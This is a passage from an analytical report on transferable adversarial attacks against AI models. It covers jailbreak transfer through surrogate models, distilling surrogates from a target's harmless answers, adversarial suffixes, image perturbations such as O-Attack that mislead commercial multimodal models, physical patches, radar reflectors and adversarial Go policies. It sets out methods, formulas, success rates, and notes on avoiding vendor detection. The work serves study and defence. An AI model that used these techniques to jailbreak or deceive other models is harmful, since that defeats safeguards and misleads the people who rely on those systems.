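Angell and colleagues then tested how well an attack's strength on one model, the surrogate, predicts its success on another, the target. Their statistic, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen attack that failed. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the surrogate predicted success no better than chance, and 1 means that it ranked every successful attack above every failed one. They computed the AUROC for all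 380 ordered pairs of models and averaged the two directions for each pair.

No pair of highly similar models had a low value, but some dissimilar pairs also had high values, so similarity seems sufficient for a high value but not necessary. The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, though only six of the 20 are that large, which leaves 15 pairs. Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose in a talk on the work.

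The AUROC measures how well an attack's strength on the surrogate predicts whether it will work on the target, not how often attacks succeed. Suppose that only ten of the 10,329 inputs work on the target and that these are also the ten strongest on the surrogate. The AUROC would be 1, even though almost every attack failed. This surrogate would be excellent for a state with a single attempt at the target, because the state could test thousands of versions in private and use the strongest.

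Such a state would still struggle to find out how good its surrogate is. Computing $m$ requires the internal representations of both models, and an attacker with only black-box access to a commercial model can see only its surrogate's. It could compare the two models' answers instead, but Angell and colleagues did not base their predictions on answers.

An audience member at Angell's talk raised the further objection that a model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, yet respond quite differently to a harmful request. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample, but replied that harmless text is a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with it is a stronger result. Both points seem right. The objection is mildly encouraging for a government that fine-tunes a commercial model in private, because the fine-tuned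 model could look almost unchanged on everyday text and still give different advice on a blockade.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), the published version of the study, adds that attacks in ordinary language that assign the model a persona transferred far more often than attacks that put the request into a cipher. Angell and colleagues take this to mean that ordinary language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of one model. If they are right, a misleading diplomatic statement or news report that fools one AI adviser may also fool others, since it is written in ordinary language.

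### Making a surrogate more similar

Shared family membership might explain the correlation. Models from one family often learn from the same data, and developers distil some of them from others. These ties could raise both similarity and transfer without either affecting the other. To test this, Angell and colleagues used distillation to make a surrogate more like its target and checked whether transfer also rose.

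Building a surrogate by distillation is an old attack method. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow described it in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), where the surrogate learns the same task that the attacker wants to disrupt. Angell and colleagues asked whether a surrogate improves even when it learns only from answers unrelated to the attack.

They used three pairs of models from different families. In each, a surrogate learned from the target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions:

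- Qwen-2.5 7B learned from Llama-3.1 8B.
- Llama-3.2 3B learned from Qwen-2.5 7B.
- Qwen-2.5 14B learned from Gemma-2 27B.

The training data also included 5,120 of the surrogate's own refusals of harmful requests, and the target never received a harmful request. Without these refusals in the training data, the surrogate would have stopped refusing and been useless for testing a jailbreak in advance.

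Similarity rose quickly and then levelled off before training ended. In the Gemma and Qwen pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the proportion of neighbours the two models shared rose from about 44% to about 59%. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. These are large changes, since similarities above 0.5 were rare among the 20 models. Distillation within one family hardly changed similarity, presumably because those models already had so much in common.

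Transfer rose after distillation in all three pairs. The gain on the fixed set of 10,329 inputs was modest, though larger for the bigger models. Angell and colleagues also used white-box access to each surrogate to design new attacks, once before distillation and once after. Angell said the improvement from distillation with these attacks was marginal for the smallest models, "almost like a 50% increase" for larger ones, and greater for even larger ones. These gains are relative, so a 50% increase would raise a transfer rate from 10% to 15%, or from 40% to 60%. Angell said that jailbreak success rates in the study were often quite low.

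The experiment supports the view that similarity helps cause transfer, but it was small. It covered three pairs, with one round of training each, and one method of designing new attacks. The largest surrogate had 14 billion weights, probably far fewer than a leading commercial model.

In one case the surrogate also acquired some of its target's resistance. A well-known jailbreak had a strength of almost 0.9 against Qwen-2.5 7B but did poorly against Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse that jailbreak too. Angell warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single jailbreak. If the effect is general, it would help an attacker who gets only one attempt, because the attacker could also use the surrogate to identify attacks that would fail.

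A vendor would have trouble spotting this kind of preparation, because the attacker asks only harmless questions. Fewer than 80 accounts could collect the 52,000 answers at the average rate per account in Anthropic's February disclosure.

### Same answers, different insides

Similar representations help an attack transfer, but they can't be strictly necessary. Two models could give the same answer to every input while storing information in completely different ways, and any input that misled one would also mislead the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) build a theory of transfer on this observation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation directly.

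Take a model that turns an input $x$ into a list of $H$ numbers, $\phi(x)$, and computes its score from that list with weights $w$. A second model stores the same information in a transformed list. An invertible matrix $Q$ describes the transformation, and the second model's weights compensate for it:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x), \qquad \tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

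The two models give every input the same score, including $x + d$ for any change $d$ the attacker chooses, so the attack transfers perfectly.

Now suppose that the attacker adds a change $r$ to the internal list instead. The first model's score moves by $w \cdot r$. In the second model the same change passes through different weights:

$$(Q^{T} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x) + r) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot (Q r)$$

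The second model's score changes by $w \cdot (Qr)$, which equals $w \cdot r$ only for particular choices of $Q$, $w$ and $r$. For example, if the first model stores two numbers as $(a, b)$, it might use the number in the first position as its score, while the second model stores them as $(b, a)$ and uses the number in the second position. Adding 1 to the first position raises the first model's score by 1 but does not change the second model's score.

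Gupta and colleagues also worked out how much of an internal attack survives when $Q$ is a random rotation. The most damaging change of a given size points along $w$. The fraction of its effect that carries over is then the cosine of the angle between $w$ and its rotated copy:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|^{2}} = \cos\theta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

With $H = 4{,}096$, the length of the list in Llama 3 8B, the average size of the carry-over is about 1.2%. It is as likely to help the defender as to harm it, because $R$ is negative half the time. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that at least 10% of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion. By comparison, the cosine between the weights of the two three-input models above is 0.76.

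The proof about inputs is valid but relies on strong assumptions. Real models agree on most ordinary inputs but not all, and they may agree least on unusual inputs such as adversarial examples. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that input attacks transfer in practice than the proof is.

One experiment used ten image classifiers that were identical apart from their random starting point. A single pattern of noise, added to pictures of one class to make the models classify them as another, worked about as well or slightly less well on classifiers that were not used to design it. Noise added to the internal layers fooled the original models but seldom the others. Allowing more noise made the attacks stronger on the original models but did not make them transfer better, which is a reason not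 to take the advice to overshoot from the three-input example too literally.

Gupta and colleagues found the same pattern in language models when they inserted adversarial numbers directly into them. The attacks almost always failed on models from other developers. But they carried over among 13 versions of one small Llama model, which the researchers had made by fine-tuning it on three data sets and saving copies during training. The internal lists of numbers of any two versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

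Up to 800 steps of fine-tuning left the model's internal geometry almost intact, so if a ministry adapts an open-weight model, an adversary who downloads the same base model may start with a very good surrogate. Heavier fine-tuning might make the ministry's model differ more from the base model, but Gupta and colleagues did not go beyond 800 steps.

Outside attackers cannot insert values into a government model's internal computation without breaking in, so they have to change the input. According to the theory, rearranging the model's internals or keeping them secret gives no protection against an input attack developed on a surrogate that behaves the same way.

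### Why jailbreak pictures failed to transfer

In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. separately tried to build pictures that would jailbreak many vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. The pictures worked on the models used to design them but on almost no others, even when Schaeffer et al. designed a picture on eight models at once. This was surprising because altered pictures transfer between image classifiers and jailbreak text transfers between language models. The distinction between inputs and representations may explain the difference.

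Gupta and colleagues suggest that a picture acts on vision-language models more like an internal change than like an input. Many of these models consist of a language model with an image reader attached. A component called a projector converts the image reader's output into the language model's internal format. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* contrasts pictures, which pass through a projector specific to each model, with text, which enters through a shared vocabulary of word fragments. Two projectors can turn the same altered picture into quite different lists of numbers.

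Two of Gupta and colleagues' experiments support this. In the first, they designed jailbreak text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others. A single attack often worked every time on some of these models and never on others. Models built on the same language model as the original pair tended to be more vulnerable, while the choice of image reader made little difference. In the second experiment, they bypassed the projector by designing the change on its output, and the attack then transferred between models.

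The claim that input attacks transfer should be qualified, because success ranged from 0% to 100% across the 14 target models. The explanation is also limited to jailbreaks of open models with attached image readers. Altered pictures can still mislead commercial image-reading models in other ways.

### The dispute over adversarial suffixes

Researchers have disagreed about transfer even for text-only attacks. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used open models to find suffixes, short strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with a harmful request when a user adds them to the end of it. The suffixes also worked on commercial models whose internals the team could not see, including ChatGPT and Claude. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested such suffixes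 on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently.

The results in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) suggest how both findings could be correct, though the researchers did not set out to settle this dispute. They generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on each of four models, or 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried the suffixes on questions they were not designed for, and in some tests on a different model.

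Their analysis relies on what interpretability researchers call a refusal direction. Average a model's internal list over many harmful requests, average it over many harmless ones, and subtract the second from the first. The result, $v$, points from "answer" towards "refuse". If $a$ is the internal list for a harmful request and $a_s$ the list for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

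$$\text{push} = a \cdot v \;-\; a_s \cdot v$$

The push was the most consistent predictor of success. When Ball and colleagues tried suffixes from Llama 3.2 on Qwen, an increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.8. Changes along other internal directions mattered less. In some models, suffixes were also less likely to work on requests that the model already represented as strongly refusable. How similar two questions were in meaning had little effect on whether a suffix made for one would work on the other.

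Transfer between models also worked better one way than the other. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is hard to jailbreak, often worked on Qwen, which is easier. Suffixes from Qwen hardly ever worked on Llama 3.2, and there were too few of these successes to say what predicted them. The linear example suggests a possible reason. A suffix has to push hard to get past a resistant model, which is more than enough for a target with a small margin, while one that only just gets past an easy model may not push hard enough to work on a resistant one.

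Two studies could reach opposite conclusions about transfer because they tested different models. Angell and colleagues, citing Meade and colleagues, note that transfer is especially unreliable against models with heavy safety training. In Ball and colleagues' data, some suffixes worked on many questions, while others failed even on the question they were made for, so a study that tries only a few suffixes could also reach either conclusion by chance.

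However, lopsidedness alone doesn't explain Zou and colleagues' success. One of the models they used to design suffixes was Vicuna, which is easy to jailbreak and should therefore make a poor surrogate for a well-defended commercial model. But Vicuna's developers had trained it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so it was in effect partly distilled from one of the targets. Angell and colleagues' experiment suggests that this would help the attack transfer.

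How researchers count successes may also have widened the gap. Some studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it contains nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues encountered this problem in their own work and concluded that weak judging makes transfer look much more common than it is.

The evidence that these explanations apply to transfer between models is thin. Most of Ball and colleagues' data concern transfer between questions within one model, and their comparison across models involves only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. They did test one part of the account by changing the search for suffixes on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell below 1.4% when the search favoured the push too heavily. The gain is in the direction they expected, but about 98% of the attempts still failed.

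In February 2026 Angell said that suffixes of this kind no longer work well on most current models. Even when they worked, they would have been poorly suited to misleading an AI adviser, because a string of nonsense in a diplomatic note would look odd to any analyst who read it.

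## Altered images: commercial models and military target recognition

A change to a photograph can be almost invisible to people, unlike a nonsense suffix. Researchers have used such changes to mislead commercial models without seeing their inner workings, and succeeded most of the time in recent tests. Attacks on military target recognition have a much weaker record in the field, where the attacker has to alter a vehicle instead of an image file.

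Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested the O-Attack method on 24 models that process both images and text, including ten leading commercial models. They designed the altered images using three public CLIP-family models as surrogates, without first trying them on the target models. The team, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, released its code with the results in September, so any state can use the method.

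### Moving a picture towards another picture's meaning

CLIP models learn to match pictures with captions. One part of the model, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another part turns a caption into a list of the same length. Training moves the lists for matching pictures and captions closer together, so the list for a photograph of geese ends up close to the list for "geese on a lake". A picture's list therefore roughly represents what the picture means.

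Suppose that the attacker has a photograph $x$ of a toy fire engine and wants models to describe it as geese on water. It picks a photograph $z$ of geese and searches for a small change $d$ that brings the list for $x + d$ close to the list for $z$. With $M$ surrogates, whose image encoders are $E_1, \dots, E_M$, the basic version of the attack is

$$d^{*} = \arg\max_{\|d\|_\infty \le e} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos\big(E_m(x + d),\, E_m(z)\big)$$

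The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The budget $e$ caps the change to each colour value of each pixel. Nie and colleagues mostly allowed 16 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. An attacker who has the surrogates' weights can calculate how each pixel affects the cosine, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat. O-Attack does this 300 times, which takes about four minutes per image on one graphics card.

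A change can score well on this formula by exploiting a quirk of the surrogates, but it will then fail on other models. Earlier methods were prone to this. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) attributes the problem to matching only a summary of the whole image, and its method, FOA-Attack, matches local details as well. A network processes a picture in successive steps, called layers, and Nie and colleagues saw a further weakness in the earlier attacks, which used only the last layer. When the team ran 1,000 captioned pictures through two surrogates and two other models, some layers shortly before the last were more similar across models than the last layers were.

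O-Attack therefore matches the two pictures across several late layers. It also crops the pictures at random and switches off random parts of the surrogates during the search, so that the change has to work under many slightly different conditions. Let $r_{m,k}$ be the similarity on surrogate $m$ for cropped view $k$, averaged over the chosen layers. The attack favours a high average and penalises disagreement:

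$$\max_{d} \;\; \operatorname{mean}(r_{m,k}) \;-\; \lambda \cdot \operatorname{variance}(r_{m,k})$$

For example, one change might score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three surrogates, while another scores 0.7 on each. Both average 0.7, but the first has a variance of 0.08 and the second has none, so O-Attack ranks the second higher. The first change depends on something that one of the three surrogates lacks, and an unseen target may lack it too.

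A second term of the same form pulls the altered photograph towards captions of the wanted picture and away from captions of the original. A GPT model wrote these captions in advance, but an open model could presumably do the same. On six of the commercial models, the full method succeeded 81.4% of the time on average. That rate fell to 64.2% without the captions, to 71.2% without the random switching, and to as low as 60.0% with one surrogate instead of three. A fourth CLIP model added less than one percentage point. An attacker therefore gains a lot from a second and third surrogate, but perhaps little from further models of the same kind.

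### Success rates on ten commercial models

To score an attack, Nie and colleagues had the target model describe the altered photograph and, separately, the picture they wanted the model to see in it. Another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. Two weak older methods in the same comparison had average success rates of only 2.1% and 0.6%, so unrelated descriptions rarely pass this test by chance.

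O-Attack averaged 77.1% with three surrogates. Two better-known earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, averaged 36.2% and 44.0% with the same three. The strongest earlier method, M-Attack-V2, reached 65.5% with four surrogates, 11.6 percentage points below O-Attack.

| Target model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 35.0% | 46.5% | 77.2% |
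| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 38.2% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6% | 50.1% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 40.9% | 41.4% | 77.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5% | 52.2% | 67.8% | 79.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9% | 37.6% | 51.4% | 64.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2% | 58.1% | 83.0% | 84.7% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1% | 40.6% | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Step 3.7 | 17.0% | 26.5% | 46.3% | 70.6% |

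The average success rate on the other 14 models was 81.7%. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 was the most resistant of all 24, at 49.2%. Smaller changes to the images worked less often. On six commercial models, halving the budget to 8 steps reduced O-Attack's success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%.

The Air Force advises GenAI.mil's users that they can get a second and third opinion from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but an official who asked all three about an altered photograph could easily get three matching wrong answers. If the three rates in the table refer to the same altered images, at least 43.8% of those images misled all three models (77.2 + 80.9 + 85.7 − 200 = 43.8). If the failures were independent, the share would be about 54%. The versions on the portal may behave differently from those tested.

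An attacker can't safely assume that a success rate will hold after the next model update. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which introduced M-Attack-V2, reports that the original M-Attack succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-5 and 8% on Claude 4.0. Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two teams' test conditions may explain part of the difference, but a state that had tested the attack on GPT-5 would have greatly overestimated its success rate on GPT-5.4.

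Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, cover parts of a picture, record how a model's description changes, and then concentrate the alteration on the regions that most affect the answer. They report success rates of up to 97% on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they studied the target model directly, and up to 93% when they studied an open model instead and never queried the target. Both figures are best cases, but they suggest that attackers lose little effectiveness by rehearsing privately on an open model instead of probing the real system, where the defender might notice.

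### A stricter criterion and more reasoning

A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because the scoring instructions give 0.5 to 0.7 for descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details". O-Attack's average score on the ten commercial models, 0.648, falls in that range. As Nie and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.9, success rates fell steadily, and at the strictest settings they approached zero for many models. O-Attack had a higher success rate than FOA-Attack at most thresholds.

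Some attacks succeeded only partly. In one test, the team altered a photograph of a motorboat to resemble sheep in a field. Most models' answers mentioned sheep, but many placed them in a red truck or trailer, and some included the boat's Yamaha logo. Seed 2.0's answer described the picture as a surreal edit. An analyst who received such an answer would probably check the photograph.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. A state that wants an adviser to overlook a warship may only need the model to describe a fishing harbour, but making the adviser identify a particular class of ship or read a false hull number takes far more precision. Older results suggest that false text is harder to produce. *Transferable Visual Adversarial Attacks for Proprietary Multimodal Large Language Models* reports success rates of 84.8% on GPT-4o and 47.1% on Claude 3.5 for changing the description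 of a scene, but only 31% and 24% for changing the text that the models read in an image, even with twice the budget.

The altered images also disrupted answers to specific questions. On a standard set of questions about photographs, six commercial models averaged 60.7% with the original pictures and 16.1% with the altered ones. Any wrong answer lowers the score, so the drop is weak evidence of whether an attacker could choose the answer a model gives.

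Nie and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to very high, and found that more reasoning did not reliably help the models catch the deception. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high effort. A difference this small is weak evidence that reasoning makes matters worse, but the result gives defenders no reason to rely on reasoning for protection. A plausible explanation is that the model reasons from an internal record of the picture that is already wrong, so it has nothing to check that record against.

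### The images and models tested

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and took the meanings they wanted to impose from 1,000 photographs in MSCOCO, a public set of everyday scenes. They turned a butterfly into a person in bed with cats and an ostrich into people riding an elephant. None of these photographs are satellite or drone pictures of military targets. In an overhead picture, a vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels, and the attacker may want to change one type of vehicle into another while leaving the rest of the scene alone. O-Attack's results don't show whether that is easier or harder than replacing a whole scene.

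Nie and colleagues warn against treating a result for one model version as a measurement of others in the same family. The Gemini model they tested was a preview of the lightweight Flash-Lite version, not Google's strongest model. The paper labels the Grok model 4.3 in its results but Grok 4.1 Fast in its list of exact versions.

Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested related attacks on the newer models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, with reasoning switched off where possible and set to low otherwise. They trained a network, SPARK, on about 50,000 pairs of pictures to almost instantly produce a promising alteration, which an existing attack then refines. Starting from SPARK's output instead of random noise raised the success rate of the strongest existing attack on the three models by 4.4 percentage points. These models are therefore not immune,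 but the gain alone doesn't show how vulnerable they are.

SPARK also reduces the computing needed to alter images. On six open models, an attack that started from its output reached 63.4% after 50 rounds of adjustment, slightly more than the same attack reached after 300 rounds from a random start. SPARK alone reached 54.9%, using about a hundredth of the computing that a rival method needed. The saving would matter to a state that wanted to post thousands of altered photographs, but hardly to one that wanted to alter a single photograph. Shahgir and colleagues have protective uses in mind, such as hiding faces from automated identification.

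### Why these images transfer and jailbreak pictures did not

O-Attack's success is consistent with the failed picture jailbreaks of 2024. A jailbreak picture has to make a model break a rule, while O-Attack only has to change what the model reports seeing.

In a test of content moderation, Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether pictures contained violence or other unsafe content. Altering the pictures cut the share of unsafe ones that GPT-5.5 caught from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude caught from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models still applied the moderation rule, but they described violent scenes as harmless ones, such as people walking near a wall, and therefore approved them.

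This suggests that training may explain the difference in transfer. Any model that can describe photographs must represent geese somehow and connect that representation to the word "geese". If several surrogates represent an altered photograph much as they represent geese, an unseen model may do the same and produce the word that its own training connected to that representation. No comparable training ensures that a pattern that weakens refusal in one model will do so in another. This explanation fits Gupta and colleagues' account of projectors, which link image readers to language models. Projectors differ, but each learns to pass on ordinary visual content correctly.

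Shared components may also help attackers. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that many image-reading models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. If a commercial model uses CLIP, a CLIP surrogate is close to a copy of its front end. Vendors seldom disclose which encoder their models use.

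Images designed to make a model take an action, rather than misdescribe what they show, still transfer poorly between model families. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested images designed to make a web-browsing model issue a particular command. Images designed on Phi-3 Vision worked 88.3% of the time on its successor, Phi-3.5 Vision, but only 15% and 4.5% of the time on two models from a different family. An attacker who wants to mislead an AI adviser can therefore expect more success with images that make it misdescribe events than with images that carry a hidden command.

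### Altering a file and altering an object

O-Attack assumes that the attacker can edit the file the model will read. This is realistic for some government uses, such as when an analyst gives an AI adviser photographs from social media or a grant office accepts attachments, because those files come from strangers. It is much less realistic for pictures from the defender's own drone or satellite, because the attacker would have to break into the network that carries them.

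Without a break-in, the attacker can only change the object and wait for the defender to photograph it. Let $p$ be the pattern that the attacker paints or attaches, and let $v$ stand for everything about the view that it cannot choose, such as angle, range, light and weather. If $\text{photo}(p, v)$ is the picture that the defender's sensor then takes, the attacker's problem on its surrogate $g$ becomes

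$$\max_{p} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\, L\big(g(\text{photo}(p, v)),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer and $L$ measures the model's error, as before. The pattern has to work on average over the views the attacker considers likely, and it has to survive printing, dirt and blur. The attacker also has to predict $\text{photo}(p, v)$, which requires knowledge of the defender's sensor as well as its model.

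| | Altered file | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | Any pixel, by a small amount | Surfaces within reach, such as a roof or the ground beside it |
| What the attacker must control | The file before it reaches the model | The object, for as long as anyone may be watching |
| What remains unknown | The target model and any processing of the file | The target model, the sensor, the angle, the range and the weather |
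| How the defender can check | Find another copy or another photograph | Look again from elsewhere or with another sensor |

Some digital attacks imitate part of this variation. Jia and colleagues vary the brightness and colour balance of the altered picture while they design it, so that the alteration depends less on exact pixel values and transfers better between models. An attacker can't use this method to predict how a painted roof will look from a drone in haze.

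### RAND's tests with a Jeep

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether an enemy could in practice hide a valuable object from the US military's recognition software. Their study for RAND predates the current image-reading models, but it is one of the few to test an attack outdoors as well as on a computer. They imagined a defender that searches for the object with cameras, radar and intercepted signals, and has people review only what the software finds.

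They first varied the attacker's knowledge by building surrogates from different amounts of information. They used these surrogates to attack a small image classifier that had ten categories to choose from and correctly labelled 73% of a set of simple photographs.

| What the attacker knew | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
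| The design only | 15% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An attacker who knew nothing about the target model did almost as much damage as one with a perfect copy of it. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the images used to train the uninformed attacker's surrogate, to imitate a different camera, the target's accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. This supports the view that a rough surrogate can be enough. However, the attacker could edit every pixel and counted any wrong answer as a success, and the target was a weak classifier that may have been unusually easy to fool.

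One possible defence backfired. The defender could split its training data, build several models and switch to a fresh one if it learned that an enemy had stolen the model in use. But each model then learns from less data, and models trained on a third of the data scored only 10% to 12% under the uninformed attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all of it.

For the field test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with areas of dense foliage and open desert while a professional drone pilot filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They fixed printed adversarial patches, colourful patterns meant to confuse a detector, to the Jeep and laid others along its route. To give the attacker the best chance, they designed the patches with full knowledge of the three detectors under test.

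The patches reduced detection to nearly zero on the computer, but outdoors they worked only at close range. With the drone at about 100 feet, they caused the software to detect the Jeep as two objects. Above roughly that height, the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The detectors were also poorly suited to the setting. Two had not been built for desert scenes, and one often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch, so the test measured mainly whether the software could locate the vehicle.

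Range is the main obstacle. A pattern just visible to a camera at 100 feet would have to be 250 times as wide to be visible to the same camera on a drone at 25,000 feet. Military cameras have better lenses, which reduce this factor, but the attacker may not know by how much. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a realistic attack would need patches at least the size of football fields. Patches that large might fit on a fixed site but would not fit on a vehicle.

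Video makes hiding harder still. Even if a patch worked on 99% of frames, they calculate, the software would identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames a second, which is frequent enough to track it. The calculation somewhat favours the defender, because neighbouring frames look nearly alike. The identifications would probably come in bursts, when the angle was bad for the patch, with longer gaps between them.

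An attacker could use a cheaper tool, the corner reflector, against synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite and works at night. The reflector is a small metal object whose three faces send the radar signal straight back, so one that is a foot wide appears as a large bright spot. Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to radar images of vehicles. The software's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57% to 32% when the reflectors were on the vehicles, but did not change when they were at random places in the scene. After the team retrained the software on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%.

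They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic papers imply. An enemy needs a good surrogate and a practical way to deliver the attack, and it usually has simpler options. Someone who breaks into a network to alter pictures could do worse damage once inside. Someone with equipment that can send false radar signals could fool human analysts as well as the software, and would have no reason to target only the software. A bright reflector used to hide an object may also draw attention to it.

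The argument about range is persuasive, but the one about retraining is weaker because the defender has to notice the attack before retraining. In RAND's own scenario, people review only positive detections, so they have no reason to look for a vehicle that the software misses. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the time it takes to discover an attack is "highly variable" and depends on luck and spot checks.

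The paper's conclusion also covers only hiding, and it leaves decoys for later work. A decoy can be useful without working in every frame or on every sensor. Even a few false detections take up the defender's time if people have to check them. In a conflict with hundreds of strikes a day, they could also waste munitions.

### Radar images with one surrogate and seven targets

The radar attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study did not need a surrogate model. Kim, Han and colleagues tested attacks that do use one in *Transferability Analysis of Adversarial Examples in CNN-based SAR Image Classification* (2025). They trained eight image classifiers of different designs on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of tank and other military vehicles. One classifier served as the surrogate and the other seven as targets. They altered images with four standard attack methods, kept those that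 fooled the surrogate, and counted how many also fooled each target.

They also divided every image into three regions (the vehicle, its radar shadow, and the grainy background known as speckle) and confined the alterations to one region at a time.

| Region altered | Average success on the seven targets |
|---|---|
| Background speckle | 33.3% |
| Shadow | 8.6% |
| Vehicle | 4.9% |

The ranking works against an attacker in the field. The attacker can change the vehicle's surface and perhaps, by changing the vehicle's outline, its shadow, but has little control over how miles of ground scatter a radar signal. Alterations to the vehicle, the region the attacker controls best, transferred worst, and fewer than one in twenty of those that fooled the surrogate also fooled a target model. Altering the vehicle and the shadow together worked better than altering either alone.

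Kim and colleagues attribute the ranking to overfitting, meaning that the attack adapts too closely to the surrogate. They argue that the vehicle carries most of the information, so each classifier learns to process it differently, and an alteration tailored to one classifier fails on another. Maps of which pixels influenced the answer are consistent with this explanation. An alteration to one vehicle changed the surrogate's map markedly but barely changed a target model's map.

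The size of the background could be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Two of the four methods capped the change to each pixel but not the total change, and the background usually covers far more pixels than the vehicle. An attack on the background could therefore make a much larger change overall. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with the same total change in each region.

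Either way, the experiment probably overstates the attacker's chances. All eight classifiers learned from the same data, whereas a foreign military's classifier and the attacker's surrogate would learn from different data. The images are small and centred on one vehicle. Kim and colleagues also edited pixels in a file, so even the 4.9% depends on the attacker being able to reproduce the pattern of echoes on a real vehicle, for a radar viewing it from an angle the attacker doesn't choose.

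## Go programs beaten by an opponent trained against a copy

An attacker can also mislead a program without tampering with its inputs. In the board game Go, both players see the whole board, and an attacker can only make legal moves. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacking program plays like a novice, yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. KataGo receives the correct position but evaluates it wrongly, so the attack resembles a feigned mobilisation more than a doctored photograph.

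### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill is judging early which groups will survive, because a group can be impossible to save long before the opponent captures it.

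KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one new position at a time. At each of its own turns in an imagined game, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha \, p(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{N-1}}{1+n(c)}$$

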